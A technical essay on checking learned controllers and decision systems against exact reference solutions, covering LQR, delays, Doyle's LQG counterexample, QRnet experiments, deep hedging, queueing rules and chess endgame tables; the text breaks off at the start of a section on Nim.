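The main condition fails if a sign changes so that the actuator obeys e du/dt = u + kx. Setting e to zero still gives u = −kx, so checking the simpler system reveals no problem. But with x held fixed, u diverges exponentially from −kx at the rate 1/e, and the loop is unstable for every positive e. Any test with a nonzero lag would reveal this.

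The condition can also hold for a while and then fail. The van der Pol oscillator, first a model of electrical circuits with vacuum tubes, can be written as

e dx/dt = x − x³/3 − y

dy/dt = x,

with x as the fast variable this time. Its fast equilibrium is stable only while x is above 1 or below −1. The slow motion carries x down to 1, where stability ends and x jumps to about −2. The theorem is reliable between jumps but not across one. Andrew Wayne (2012), in *Emergence and singular limits*, uses this oscillator against Batterman, arguing that the full equations explain its behaviour completely even though the limit is singular.

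### A delay with a threshold

A pure delay behaves differently from a lag. Let the one-variable LQR rule act on a measurement that is τ time units old:

dx/dt = x(t) − 2.414x(t − τ).

At the edge of stability, the state oscillates steadily without growing or shrinking. Substituting exp(iωt) gives iω = 1 − 2.414 exp(−iωτ), which splits into two conditions:

2.414 cos ωτ = 1

2.414 sin ωτ = ω

Squaring and adding the conditions gives ω² = 2.414² − 1, so ω = 2.197. The first condition gives ωτ = 1.144, and dividing by ω gives τ = 0.52. The loop is stable for shorter delays and unstable for longer ones.

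| Delay | Rate at which disturbances die away |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1.41 |
| 0.1 | 1.93 |
| 0.2 | 3.76 |
| 0.3 | 1.49 |
| 0.4 | 0.55 |
| 0.5 | 0.07 |
| 0.6 | −0.20 (they grow) |

Short delays speed up the return because the controller reacts to an older and therefore larger deviation, so it pushes harder. Beyond a delay of about 0.18, the loop starts to overshoot and the benefit disappears. Someone who measured only at 0 and 0.1 would conclude that delay helps.

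The limit of zero delay is regular, and a controller that passes tests near it does work at those delays. Testing closer and closer to zero would therefore never reveal the threshold. The tester has to try delays up to the longest the machine will have, and some distance past it. Higher gains lower the threshold. With a gain of 10 it falls to 0.15, and no constant gain stabilises this system with a delay of 1 or more.

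Some controllers fail at every delay, however short. Suppose the controller also reacts to the rate of change, with u = −2.414x − 2 dx/dt. Without delay, the closed loop is 3 dx/dt = −1.414x, which is stable. With a delay, any sudden change in speed recurs after each delay with the opposite sign and twice the size. Halving the delay makes the growth faster. A single run with a short delay would expose this singular limit.

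### An optimal regulator joined to an optimal estimator

LQR needs the whole state, but sensors often report only part of it, with noise. Engineers add a Kalman filter, which combines the measurements with a model of the system to estimate the whole state. For a linear system with Gaussian noise, feeding the filter's estimate into LQR gives the best possible controller, called linear quadratic Gaussian (LQG) control. The two parts can be designed and checked separately.

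On its own, LQR tolerates large errors in actuator strength. With a single action, the loop stays stable if the actuator pushes half as hard as the model assumes, or harder by any factor. *Guaranteed margins for LQG regulators* (Doyle, 1978) showed that LQG control has no similar guarantee.

John Doyle's counterexample has two state variables:

dx₁/dt = x₁ + x₂ + w

dx₂/dt = x₂ + u + w

The sensor reports x₁ plus noise of unit intensity, and w is a random disturbance of intensity σ. The cost is q(x₁ + x₂)² + u². The regulator multiplies the sum of the two estimates by f = 2 + √(4 + q), and the estimator corrects both of them with the gain d = 2 + √(4 + σ). Suppose that the actuator is m times as strong as the filter assumes. The joined loop can be stable only if

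1 + (1 − m)df > 0,

which means that m must be less than 1 + 1/df. Both f and d are always greater than 4, so an actuator that is 6.25% too strong destabilises the loop for every choice of q and σ. With q and σ at 10,000, an excess of 0.01% is enough. A second condition sets a similar limit on weakness. If the regulator saw both variables directly, the loop would be stable for every m above 2/f, which is always less than a half.

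In Doyle's example, the margin shrinks as σ grows, even though a larger σ means a better sensor relative to the disturbances and might be expected to bring LQG control closer to LQR. The disturbance also acts on x₁, so even a perfect record of x₁ does not show cleanly how x₂ behaves.

A network that imitated this controller exactly would pass every comparison with the reference rule, because the fault is in the rule itself. Its regulator and estimator would also pass if tested separately. To find the fault, the tester has to run the two together in the loop, with the actuator a few per cent stronger and then weaker than in the model. This test is easy to add.

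### Loop transfer recovery

According to *An approach to the LQG/LTR design problem with specifications for finite-dimensional SISO* (2025), Doyle's counterexample led to considerable research in the 1980s on restoring the lost margins. Doyle had already suggested the main idea in 1978, and he and Gunter Stein developed it in 1979 as loop transfer recovery. The designer computes the estimator as if extra noise entered the system where the action does, then raises the intensity of this fictitious noise. Under the right conditions, the joined loop approaches the LQR loop as the intensity goes to infinity.

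Doyle's own system shows the effect if the disturbance in the estimator's design acts only on x₂, where u acts. With q = 1, the loop tolerates these actuator strengths:

| Intensity of the assumed noise | Weakest actuator | Strongest actuator |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.91 | 1.08 |
| 10⁶ | 0.52 | 6.05 |
| 10¹² | 0.47 | 167 |
| LQR with the full state | 0.47 | no limit |

The design does approach LQR in the limit, but it is far from that limit at intensity 1. A tester who knows only that a controller approaches LQR in some limit knows little about its margins at the setting in use, and has to measure them there.

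MIT OpenCourseWare's lecture notes say that, for recovery, the system must have as many measurements as actions and no unstable zeros. If a system has an unstable zero, some growing action can drive its internal state ever further from equilibrium while the measured output stays at zero. Engineers call a stable system without such zeros "minimum phase", and they often use the term for unstable systems without them too. Aircraft commonly break the second condition because raising the nose with the elevator at first makes the aircraft sink slightly.

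*About the loss of robustness of the LQG/LTR compensator* (Ursu and Toader, 2026) reproduces a formula from Doyle and Stein that shows why the condition is needed. The joined loop matches the LQR loop only if the estimator satisfies an equation that contains the inverse of the system's response from action to measurement. In effect, the estimator has to work backwards from the sensor reading to what the state must have been. An unstable zero makes this inverse unstable, because the growing internal motion does not appear in the measurement.

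*A generalization of the Linear Quadratic Gaussian Loop Transfer Recovery procedure (LQG/LTR)* reports that recovery also makes the original cost significantly worse as the assumed noise rises. At an intensity of 10¹² in the example, the estimator corrects x₂ with a gain of about a million, which greatly amplifies sensor noise.

### Systems that look alike without feedback

Engineers often check a model by applying the same input to the model and the machine and comparing the responses. A textbook example by Karl Johan Åström and Richard Murray, which JuliaControl's *When are two systems similar?* works through in code, shows why this can mislead. It has three systems:

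1. dx/dt = −x + 100u
2. the same, with two lags of 0.025 time units in series
3. dx/dt = x + 100u

With a constant input of 1, the outputs of systems 1 and 2 both rise to 100 over a few time units, and a little measurement noise makes them very hard to tell apart. The output of system 3 grows without limit.

With feedback u = r − x, where r is the target, system 1 settles at a rate of 101, but system 2 becomes unstable. By the Routh criterion, a loop with lags of 0.025 is stable only if the total gain is below about 84, and here it is 100. System 3, which looked unusable without feedback, settles at a rate of 99 and behaves almost identically to system 1.

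A better measure of similarity has to take feedback into account. The ν-gap, which FBSwiki's *Robust Performance* calls the Vinnicombe metric, runs from 0 for identical systems to 1. JuliaControl computes a ν-gap of 0.02 between systems 1 and 3, and 0.89 between 1 and 2. If a controller stabilises one system with a certain robustness margin, measured in a matching way, it also stabilises every system whose ν-gap from the first is smaller than that margin. Frank (2018), in *Control Theory Tutorial*, also concludes from this example that systems' responses without feedback are no guide to how variations among them affect a feedback loop.

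An engineer who fitted system 1 to recordings of system 2 would therefore derive a reference rule for the wrong machine. More recordings without feedback would hardly help, but closing the loop at a low gain would. With u = 0.2(r − x), system 2 is stable and well damped. As the engineer raises the feedback gain, its oscillations take longer to die away, and at a gain of about 0.84 they no longer die away.

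## Experiments on learned controllers near an equilibrium

*Neural network optimal feedback control with enhanced closed loop stability* (Nakamura-Zimmerer, Gong and Kang, 2021) began an early series of experiments on networks trained to improve on LQR. The team found that networks with low test error often failed to hold a system at its target. In one simulation, the network followed the optimal trajectory closely for about 15 time units and then lost control. To remedy this, they put LQR inside the network. A second trial in 2022 added designs that match the LQR gain exactly.

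### Ways to put LQR inside a network

The one-variable system dx/dt = x + u is enough to show how the designs differ. Its LQR controller is u = −2.414x. N is an ordinary network, and the team calls every design that adds LQR to N a QRnet.

| Design | Action | Behaviour at the target |
|---|---|---|
| Standard network | N(x) | Action and gain both depend on training |
| Original QRnet | −2.414x − ½N′(x) | Action may not be zero; gain approximate |
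| 2021 designs | −2.414x + N(x) − N(0) | Zero action; gain approximate |
| 2022 "Jacobian" designs | −2.414x + N(x) − N(0) − N′(0)x | Zero action; exact LQR gain |
| 2022 "matrix" designs | −2.414x + (N(x) − N(0))x | Zero action; exact LQR gain |

In the original QRnet, the network adds a correction to LQR's estimate of the remaining cost, and the controller computes its action from the slope of the total. (Far from the target, the design also compresses the LQR estimate with a logarithm, which the table leaves out.) If N has a slope of 0.1 at zero, the state settles at about −0.035 instead of the target. The 2021 designs remove this offset by subtracting N(0). Their gain is −2.414 + N′(0), so the loop is locally stable if N′(0) is below 1.414.

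The 2022 designs need extra computation to get the gain exactly right. The Jacobian design recomputes the network's own gain matrix at every training step, although it can store the result once training ends. The matrix design avoids that but needs a larger output layer. For a system with 64 states and 2 controls, its network outputs 128 numbers instead of 2. Nakamura-Zimmerer and colleagues found that neither design was consistently better. They also built a second version of each, in which the network approximates the slope of the cost and a formula turns that slope into an action.

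The designs that output actions directly end with a smooth limiter, which keeps the action within the actuator's range and has a slope of 1 at the target. With limits of −1 and 1, the limiter is tanh. It preserves the gain but alters the first correction to the linear rule. If N contributes nothing, the action is tanh(−2.414x), which expands near the target as −2.414x + 4.69x³ + …, whereas the optimal action for this linear system is exactly −2.414x until it reaches the limit. The network has to learn to cancel the cubic term, and none of the team's tests measured whether it did.

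### A fluid-like system with 64 states

The main test problem is a modified Burgers equation, a simplified model of fluid flow along a line. The state is the flow's profile at 64 points. One term steepens the profile, another smooths it, and a third, which the team added, makes disturbances grow unless the two controls counteract them.

For each design, the team trained ten controllers on each data set size, each with different random trajectories and starting weights. In 2021 the sets held 8, 16, 32, 64 or 128 optimal trajectories. In 2022 the team measured accuracy on 500 further trajectories. All the networks had five layers of 32 units, and training took less than eight minutes. The team then ran three tests on each controller.

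The first test checked local stability. For a one-variable system, this means checking the sign of one rate, such as the −1.414 in dx/dt = −1.414x. A system with 64 states has 64 such rates, which are the eigenvalues of the closed loop's Jacobian, and all must have negative real parts. With a standard network, the equilibrium may be slightly away from the target, so the team located the actual equilibrium and computed the eigenvalues there.

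For the second test, the team simulated the closed loop from 100 random starts at the edge of the training region and recorded the largest distance from the target at the end of any run. For the third, they compared the accumulated cost in these runs with the optimal cost.

Standard networks were not even locally stable unless they were highly accurate. The 2021 and 2022 designs were locally stable at every data set size. For the 2022 designs, this was certain in advance.

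The simulations gave a similar result. In the 2022 trial, only the most accurate standard networks returned the state to the equilibrium from every starting point, and in the 2021 trial some very accurate ones failed. All controllers with the 2021 and 2022 designs succeeded from every starting point, even those with poor test accuracy. Two of the 50 original QRnet controllers in the 2021 trial failed, so an LQR term alone did not guarantee success.

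These results are strong, but they come from samples. The 2021 trial included 100 controllers of the two new designs. If their failures are independent, zero failures in 100 is consistent with a failure rate of up to 3% at the 95% confidence level. The same limit applies to each controller's 100 starts.

Among the controllers that stabilised the system, those with lower test error came closer to the optimal cost, and in 2022 all of them beat plain LQR. The LQR term therefore made the controllers reliable without worsening their performance. The 2021 trial also showed that the gain in reliability didn't come from changing what the network learns, because standard networks that output the action directly were as likely to fail as those that approximated the cost.

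### Why accurate networks can still fail

The 2021 work includes a partial explanation. If a controller's action is within a small enough δ of the optimum at every state in a region, any state that starts close enough to the target ends up within a distance proportional to δ of it. In the one-variable example, the closed loop is dx/dt = −1.414x plus an error of at most δ, so the state ends within 0.71δ of zero.

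δ is the largest error anywhere in the region, but a test set gives only the largest error at the sampled states. If the error were dangerously large in one millionth of the region, there would be a 94% chance that all 66,060 points in the 2021 test set missed that part, even if they had been drawn independently and uniformly. But the points lay along 400 trajectories, so they covered less of the region than independent points would have. Two networks with the same measured accuracy can therefore differ in stability.

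### A simulated aircraft

The aircraft in the 2022 trial is harder to control. The state of this small fixed-wing drone is 13 numbers for its position, velocity, orientation and rotation, and the controller sets the throttle, ailerons, elevator and rudder. The drone has to return to level flight at 20 metres per second on a commanded course and altitude. It may start up to 150 metres too high or too low, at any roll angle and heading, with its nose pointing anywhere from straight down to straight up. Its wings stall at an angle of attack of 20°, beyond which the aerodynamics change sharply.

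The team trained ten controllers of each type on 32, 64, 128 and 256 trajectories, using only the designs that output actions directly. Most standard networks failed, including well-trained ones. Some were not even locally stable, and others held the aircraft steady at the wrong altitude or on the wrong course.

The networks with an LQR term did clearly better, but Nakamura-Zimmerer and colleagues report that all three such designs, including the two with the exact LQR gain, had some difficulty stabilising the aircraft across the full range of starts. LQR alone also failed from some starts, including some from which the combined controllers recovered. In one run that started off course with the nose dropping fast, LQR's control cost was 36.44% above the optimum, compared with 0.95% for a matrix design trained on 256 trajectories.

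Some controllers that match LQR perfectly at the equilibrium fail elsewhere in practice, and these failures were found without searching for contrived examples.

### Whether the limit explains the wider success

The controllers with an LQR term were more reliable both near the target and far from it. This may be because they match LQR in the limit, but three results count against that explanation.

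On the Burgers problem, the 2021 designs did as well as the exact ones, although their gains only approximated LQR's. On the aircraft, an exact gain did not prevent failures. The most telling result is from a preliminary experiment that Nakamura-Zimmerer and colleagues mention briefly in 2021, in which a design with better guarantees at the target did worse away from it. They modified the original QRnet so that the network multiplied the LQR cost estimate instead of adding to it. This put the equilibrium exactly at the target and made the gain there a multiple, κ, of LQR's. The equilibrium is stable as long as κ is above one half, and after training it always was. On a large test region, however, this design did no better than a standard network and significantly worse than the original QRnet, which guarantees neither an equilibrium at the target nor stability there. The team gives no figures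 for the modified design, and it was not an exact match for LQR because κ need not equal 1.

A likelier explanation is that the LQR term acts over the whole region, so the network only has to learn the difference between LQR and the optimal controller. Where the network learns that difference poorly, the LQR term still contributes a reasonable action. This would also explain why the designs had more trouble with the aircraft, where LQR itself fails from some starting states. The 2022 designs cap the LQR term at the actuator's limits so that the network does not have to cancel an excessive linear action far from the target.

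One could separate the two explanations by giving the network a built-in term that has the right gain at zero but fades quickly with distance, such as −2.414x × exp(−(x/0.009)²). If the limit were responsible for the wider success, this design should do as well as one with the full LQR term. Neither trial included this comparison, and the team lists the reasons for the improvement as an open question.

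### Correcting the gain after training

Karg and Lucia (2020) showed in *Stability and feasibility of neural network-based controllers via output range analysis* that the gain of a network of threshold units can also be set after training. Such a network divides the state space into pieces, and within each piece its action is a gain times the state plus a constant. Karg and Lucia change the last layer's weights just enough that, in the piece containing the equilibrium, the gain equals LQR's and the constant is zero.

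This works if the hidden units that are active near the equilibrium carry enough information about the state, which generally takes at least as many active units as state variables. The boundaries between the pieces don't move because they depend only on the earlier layers. But the last layer affects the action in every piece, so the correction also alters the controller far from the equilibrium. Keeping the change to the weights as small as possible limits this side effect.

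Afterwards the network equals LQR throughout the central piece. This is stronger than having the right gain at one point, because it establishes correct behaviour in a neighbourhood of known size.

Karg and Lucia's example has two state variables, one action limited to between −1 and 1, and a network with a single layer of ten units. The correction was tiny, and the state followed almost the same path with or without it, but only the corrected controller brought the state all the way to the equilibrium. They call the system a double integrator, meaning an object that moves freely along a line, but the matrices they print describe an oscillator. Without control, its state circles the equilibrium without growing, so this is a mild test of stability.

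A separate calculation extends the guarantee beyond the central piece. For a linear system, the states that the closed loop can reach in a given number of steps can be computed with a mixed-integer linear program, an optimisation problem in which some variables can only be 0 or 1. Each unit has one such variable per step, which records whether the unit is on or off. Karg and Lucia first showed that one step from any permitted state leads to another permitted state, so the controller never breaks the limits on the state. They then showed that after six steps from any permitted start, the state is in a region that it cannot leave and in which the network acts as LQR, so LQR's proof of stability applies from then on.

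The LQR limit ensures that the state converges once it is close to the equilibrium, and the calculation proves that it gets close. The calculation becomes harder as networks grow because more on–off patterns are possible. Ten units have at most 1,024 patterns, while 192 units, as many as in InnoCube's controller, have up to about 6 × 10⁵⁷. Solvers don't have to check every pattern, but the worst-case amount of computation still grows very quickly.

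### Reaching LQR without a model

Karg and Lucia need the system's equations to compute the LQR gain. In 2021, Perdomo, Umenberger and Simchowitz proved in *Stabilizing Dynamical Systems via Policy Gradient Methods* that a learning method can reach nearly the same gain using only a simulator. Their method adjusts a linear rule, not a network, by policy gradient, changing the gains step by step in the direction that lowers the cost.

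Policy gradient normally needs a controller that already stabilises the system. If the state grows, the total cost is infinite and gives no direction for improvement. Discount annealing avoids this by first multiplying the cost at step t by γᵗ, with γ small enough to keep the total finite even if the controller does nothing. It then raises γ in stages to 1, where there is no discount.

Take the system in which the next state is 2x + u, with a cost of x² + u² at each step. With a discount factor of γ = 0.2, doing nothing has a finite cost, and the best rule is u = −0.618x. This rule is too weak to stabilise the system, and the state still grows by 38% per step. But its cost remains finite up to about γ = 0.52, so the method can start from this rule when it raises γ. At γ = 0.45 the best gain is −1.213, which already stabilises the system. At γ = 1 it is −1.618, the LQR gain.

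The stages are necessary because, as Perdomo and colleagues prove, solving a single heavily discounted problem gives a controller that leaves the real system unstable in some cases. For linear systems, they prove that the full procedure finds a near-optimal, stabilising controller using a number of simulator queries that grows polynomially with the problem's difficulty. For smooth nonlinear systems, they prove that if training starts close enough to the equilibrium, the procedure finds a controller that has nearly the lowest LQR cost for the linearised system and stabilises the nonlinear system within some neighbourhood of the equilibrium.

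The experiments tested the method on a simulated cart and pole. In each experiment, the training runs started at a fixed distance from the upright equilibrium. The experiments then measured the radius of the largest ball of starting states from which the trained controller recovered, with five training runs per distance.

| Distance of training starts | Radius of recovery |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.702–0.704 |
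| 0.3 | 0.711–0.713 |
| 0.5 | 0.727–0.734 |
| 0.6 | 0.731–0.744 |
| 0.7 | 0.769–0.777 |
| LQR, computed from the linearised equations | 0.703 |

When training started close to the equilibrium, the gain and the radius of recovery were both almost equal to LQR's. As the starts moved farther out, the gain moved away from LQR's and the controller improved. At a distance of 0.7, the radius was about 10% larger than LQR's, and the average cost over starts at that distance was about 8% lower. At around 0.75, some training runs failed because the simulated state diverged.

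A strict comparison of gains with LQR's would rank these controllers in the wrong order for performance over the wider region. A linear rule has the same gain in every state. The LQR gain is best very close to the equilibrium, but a different gain is a better compromise over a larger area. A network can avoid this compromise because its slope can equal LQR's at the equilibrium and change farther out. A tester should therefore check whether a controller's gain can vary with the state before treating a departure from LQR as a fault.

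### Learning methods on LQR

Other researchers have used LQR to compare learning methods, as Recht recommends in his Linearization Principle. In 2018 the main candidates were policy gradient, random search and model-based control.

Random search changes the gain itself. For dx/dt = x + u, the total cost of the rule u = −kx starting from x = 1 is (1 + k²)/(2(k − 1)). If k is currently 3, the method tries 3.1 and 2.9, finds costs of 2.526 and 2.476, and lowers k. Repeating this brings k to 2.414. The policy-gradient methods of the time instead varied the actions at random during a run and estimated from the results how to change the gain. A model-based method uses its measurements to estimate the system's coefficients and then solves the Riccati equation. If the system has one variable and no noise, two measured steps are usually enough to determine the coefficients.

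*Simple random search provides a competitive approach to reinforcement learning* reports that random search found nearly optimal gains for a difficult LQR problem over a hundred runs, but needed more data than model-based methods. Recht wrote the same year that random search appeared to do better than policy gradient on simple linear problems.

He then tested the converse of his principle, that a method that works on linear problems also works on harder ones, using simulated robots that had to walk as far and as fast as possible. With a few small changes, random search using only linear controllers matched or exceeded the best published results on these tasks, including one with a humanoid with 22 degrees of freedom.

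Recht concluded that the walking tasks were easy, so this result is weaker support for testing methods on LQR first than it appears. The simulator smooths the moments when a foot touches the ground, which are the hardest part of walking, and the best humanoid moved in a way that he doubted would work on a real robot. A task that a fixed gain can solve is also closer to LQR than it looks. The humanoid learned slowly in almost a quarter of the runs, and Recht saw similar variation between runs on LQR itself.

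### Systems built around a known answer

LQR has a known optimum only because it is linear. To compare methods on nonlinear systems, Ibrahim, Ouerdane and colleagues (*Benchmarking Reinforcement Learning via Stochastic Converse Optimality*, 2026) choose the lowest achievable cost first and then work out which dynamics would make it correct.

Here is a small example of the method. Let the cost at each step be s² + a², where s is the state and a the action, and discount it by 0.9 per step. Suppose that the action's effect on the next state is p cos(s) × a, so control is strongest at s = 0 and p sets its overall strength. Now require the lowest achievable cost to be 2s² plus a constant. The optimality condition then determines how the state moves without control, apart from its sign:

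next state = s√(0.556 + p²cos²s) + p cos(s) × a + noise,

and the optimal action is

a* = −p s cos(s)/√(0.556 + p²cos²s).

As with LQR, the noise does not change the best action. With p = 1, the LQR rule near zero is a = −0.802s. At s = 0.1, LQR and the optimum agree to within 0.3%. At s = 1.5, LQR gives −1.20, but the optimal action is −0.14 because control has almost no effect there. A tester could check a trained controller against an exact answer both near zero and far from it.

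Ibrahim and colleagues build larger systems in this way and vary them by adding state-dependent rotations that leave the chosen cost correct. One family resembles a robot arm with several joints, and another resembles a vehicle steered through its accelerations. Before releasing a system, they check numerically that the optimality equation holds on a grid of states and that the optimal controller keeps the simulated state bounded.

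They trained five standard reinforcement-learning algorithms on these systems. PPO and A2C learn only from their most recent runs, while SAC, TD3 and DDPG also reuse stored data from earlier ones. The table gives the average optimality gap, which is a controller's extra cost divided by the optimal cost, so a gap of 1 means the controller's cost is twice the optimal cost.

| Algorithm | Arm, random starts | Arm, one repeated start | Vehicle |
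|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 332 | 65 | 16 |
| TD3 | 59 | 1,530 | 12,200 |
| SAC | 165 | 1,510 | 7,760 |
| A2C | 2,360 | 1,110 | 5,600 |
| DDPG | 2,290 | 648 | 14,600 |

Even where the gap was smallest, the cost was about 17 times the optimum. A benchmark that only ranked the algorithms would have put PPO first on the vehicle without showing how far it was from a good controller.

The ranking depends on the training conditions. With random starts, TD3 and SAC did best on the arm, probably because their stored data covered many states. With one repeated start, both fell behind PPO by a factor of more than 20. On the vehicle, PPO and A2C received much more training than the others, which explains part of PPO's lead but not all of it, since A2C had the same advantage and still had a gap of 5,600.

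These averages are also uncertain. A few runs in which the state diverges can dominate a mean, and the 95% interval for TD3 on the vehicle runs from 4,200 to 22,400. Ibrahim and colleagues report costs but not gains at the equilibrium, so their results do not show whether the controllers with large gaps would have passed a correspondence-limit test. Measuring both on the same controllers would give the pass rates needed to judge how informative a pass is.

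The learned controllers fell further behind the optimum as the control strength p, a continuous parameter, increased. Ibrahim and colleagues had expected weak control to make the problems harder. They suggest that stronger control magnifies every error in the action, and that the optimal controller benefits more from the extra strength than the learned ones do.

Another possible reason is that the construction keeps the lowest achievable cost fixed as p changes, so the dynamics must become harder to control as control gets stronger. In the small example, the state near zero decays without any action when p is below two thirds and grows when p is above it, so raising p from 0.5 to 0.8 turns a system that settles by itself into one that needs constant correction. A comparison across values of p therefore mixes the effect of stronger control with the effect of dynamics that are harder to control.

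As p goes to zero, the arm's uncontrolled motion becomes linear and the optimal torques shrink in proportion to p, with a known formula for the leading term. This limit involves a property of the system rather than its state, and a controller that receives p as an input could be tested there. The reported values of p (0.5, 0.6 and 0.8) are far from that limit.

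## Experiments on trading, queues and games with exactly known answers

Ibrahim and colleagues had to work backwards when building their test systems so that each would have an exact answer. In finance, queueing and board games, exact answers to some special cases are already known from mathematics or computation, so a tester can measure a learned system's error in those cases and then test it in others. Most of these experiments began before 2025, and their error rates describe the systems of that time.

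### Hedging an option

A bank that sells a call option promises to pay the buyer the amount by which a share's price exceeds an agreed level on a set date. The bank offsets, or hedges, this risk by holding some of the shares and adjusting the holding as the price moves. In an idealised market with continuous trading and no trading costs, a formula gives the holdings that cancel the risk completely.

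In *Deep Hedging*, Buehler, Gonon and colleagues (2018) trained networks to hedge without this formula. The limit is the trading cost going to zero, and the reference rule is the formula's hedge. Their simulated market followed the Heston model, in which the share's volatility changes at random, so the bank also traded a second instrument that depends on volatility. The bank adjusted its holdings once a day over the option's 30-day term.

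With no trading costs, the learned hedge and the formula's hedge left very similar errors on new simulated price paths, and their holdings were similar across a grid of prices and volatilities. The team showed this agreement in charts and gave no single figure for the gap. They had trained the network to minimise the average loss over the worst half of outcomes. When they trained it on the worst 1% instead, it produced a different hedge, with smaller extreme losses and a larger average error. This difference from the formula is not a mistake, because the network was trained for a different goal. The formula is also exact only for continuous trading, so a hedge that matches it once a day is not necessarily the best daily hedge.

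The second check concerns small trading costs. Suppose that each trade costs a fraction ε of its value. The bank should then ignore small mismatches and trade only when its holding drifts more than some distance w from the costless hedge. The risk from the mismatch grows as w², while a narrower band forces more trading, at a cost proportional to ε/w. Leaving out constants, the bank minimises

w² + ε/w.

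The total is smallest when w³ = ε/2, where it equals 1.89 × ε^(2/3). The price the bank must charge for the option therefore rises with the two-thirds power of the trading cost.

This law gives the first correction to the costless price. A network that rebalanced to the costless hedge every day would pass the zero-cost check perfectly, but its extra price would be proportional to ε. Halving a small cost would halve that extra price, whereas the extra price under the right strategy falls by only 37%.

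Buehler and colleagues computed prices at five cost levels, each half the one before. In the Black–Scholes model, which has constant volatility, the results closely followed the two-thirds power law that theorists had already derived. The fitted exponent was also very close to two thirds in the Heston model with two instruments, for which there was no theoretical or numerical result to compare with.

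The check tests the exponent but not the constant multiplier. A band twice the right width at every cost level would give the same exponent but make the extra price two thirds too high. In this experiment, the law also holds only in a middle range of costs. The team measured the price increase relative to the price for continuous trading, but a bank that trades once a day carries some risk even when trading is free. At very small costs, that risk accounts for most of the measured increase.

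A zero-cost test can miss a fault, as one comparison showed. The team tried a simpler network that did not receive its current holdings as input. It did about as well as the full network when trading was free, since the right holding then depends only on the market, but it did worse when trading had a cost, because whether a trade is worthwhile then depends on what the bank already holds.

In *No-Transaction Band Network*, Imaki, Imajo and colleagues (2021) built the no-transaction band into the network's design, and their network found better hedges faster than a standard one. Because the band is built in, as the LQR gain is in some controllers, checking for it provides no evidence about anything else the network has learned.

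The team also tested a case with a known bound instead of a known answer, in which one network hedged options in five independent markets at once. Each market can always be hedged separately, so the lowest achievable squared error is at most five times that for one market. A network trained on one market had an error of 0.20. The network trained on all five had an error of 1.13, about 13% more than five times the single-market network's error.

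All these markets were simulated. *Hedging Goals* (2021) warns that an exact hedging rule can be "arbitrarily bad" when prices don't follow the assumed dynamics. A network that closely matches the rule has the same weakness.

### Which job to do first

Queueing theory has simple rules that are exactly right for one server but can fail for two. Suppose a workshop has one machine and two waiting jobs. Job A takes 2 hours and costs 5 per hour until it is finished. Job B takes 1 hour and costs 2 per hour until it is finished. Doing A first costs 2 × 5 + 3 × 2 = 16, and doing B first costs 1 × 2 + 3 × 5 = 17.

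If A goes first, it delays B by 2 hours, which costs 4. If B goes first, it delays A by 1 hour, which costs 5. The same comparison applies to any two neighbours in a longer line, so the lowest-cost order ranks jobs by hourly cost divided by duration, highest first. That ratio is 2.5 for A and 2 for B, so A goes first. Engineers call this the cμ rule, where c is the cost per hour and μ is the number of jobs the machine can finish per hour.

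Now suppose that A also needs a moment on a second machine, which is busy with earlier work for the next b hours. A cannot leave until those b hours have passed, however early it finishes on the first machine.

| Hours until the second machine is free | Cost with A first | Cost with B first |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 16 | 17 |
| 2.2 | 17 | 17 |
| 3 | 21 | 17 |

The cμ rule is correct in the limiting case where the second machine is free, and it remains correct up to 2.2 hours. Beyond that, hurrying A only delays B. Testing a learned scheduler with the second machine free could confirm that it follows the rule, but not whether it switches at the right point.

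For a small network of queues, a computer can list every combination of queue lengths and calculate the best decision for each. Ten queues of up to 20 jobs each have about 17 trillion combinations, too many for this method. In *Queueing Network Controls via Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Dai and Gluzman (2020) trained schedulers on both small and large networks. Where they could compute the optimum, the learned schedulers came close to it. In larger networks, they could show only that the schedulers beat the best hand-written rules, so the distance from the optimum is unknown.

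Stock control has two limits in which a simple rule works well. If deliveries arrive immediately and there is no fixed charge per order, a shop should top its stock up to a fixed level. If deliveries take very long and customers who find the shelf empty go elsewhere, ordering the same amount every time is close to optimal. Between these limits the problem is hard. Gijsbrechts and co-authors found in *Can Deep Reinforcement Learning Improve Inventory Management?* (2022) that learned policies could match the best existing rules on such problems.

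For large systems, researchers often use the fluid limit, which replaces individual jobs with a smooth flow. If the standard deviation of job lengths is about equal to their mean, the total work typically varies by about 10% for 100 jobs and about 1% for 10,000, so the approximation improves as queues grow. In *Optimal Control of Fluid Restless Multi-armed Bandits*, Bertsimas, Kim and Niño-Mora (2026) trained decision trees to divide limited effort among several projects in fluid models, with applications to machine maintenance, epidemics and fisheries. The trees gave answers up to 26 million times faster than the numerical solver they imitated.

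However, the solver's answers are not an exact reference. They satisfy a condition that is necessary for optimality but not sufficient, so a tree that copied the solver perfectly could still be worse than the best policy by an unknown amount.

### Chess endgames

In chess, exact answers are available when few pieces remain. *Learning to Play* (2026) describes how programmers compute endgame tables by working backwards from every checkmate. The computer marks a position as won if some move leads to a position that is lost for the opponent, and as lost if every move leads to a position that the opponent wins. It repeats this until nothing changes, and the remaining positions are draws. Such tables now cover every position with up to seven pieces, counting the kings.

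Haque, Wei and Müller (2022), in *On the Road to Perfection?*, compared Leela Chess Zero with these tables. Leela is an open-source program that learned by playing against itself, following the method of DeepMind's AlphaZero. Its network suggests moves, and a search then examines likely continuations. They tested every position with three or four pieces in which a wrong move could change the result, leaving out trivial endgames. They counted a move as a mistake only if it turned a win into a draw or loss, or a draw into a loss, so a move that merely delayed a win was correct.

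| | Mistakes in 54,031 three-piece positions | Mistakes in 20.6 million four-piece positions |
|---|---|---|
| Weak network alone | 568 | 2,061,880 |
| Weak network with search | 13 | 171,936 |
| Strong network alone | 5 | 47,581 |
| Strong network with search | 0 | 714 |

With search, the strong network played every three-piece position perfectly but made about one mistake in 29,000 four-piece positions. Without search, its error rate was 25 times higher with four pieces than with three.

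Mistakes were more common in rare types of position. In queen-versus-rook endgames, only 3.4% of the tested positions are draws. Without search, the strong network made mistakes in 2% of those draws but in only 0.15% of the won positions. More search usually helped, but not always. In one position the network's first choice would have won, but searches of up to 1,600 simulations replaced it with a move that only drew. With about 2,700 or more simulations, the program settled on the winning move.

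Haque's master's thesis, *On the Road to Perfection?* (2021), extended the comparison to five pieces. Husna and Müller (2025) report in *Analysing KataGo* that some of the difficult five-piece endgames were far too hard for even the strongest network with a deep search.

### Nim, where the rule is always available

The chess tables stop at seven pieces, but the game of Nim has a short rule that gives the right move in every position. Two players take turns choosing a heap and removing one or more counters from it, and whoever takes the last counter wins.

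To find the right move, write each heap in binary and count the ones in each column. For heaps of 1, 3, 5, 7 and 9:

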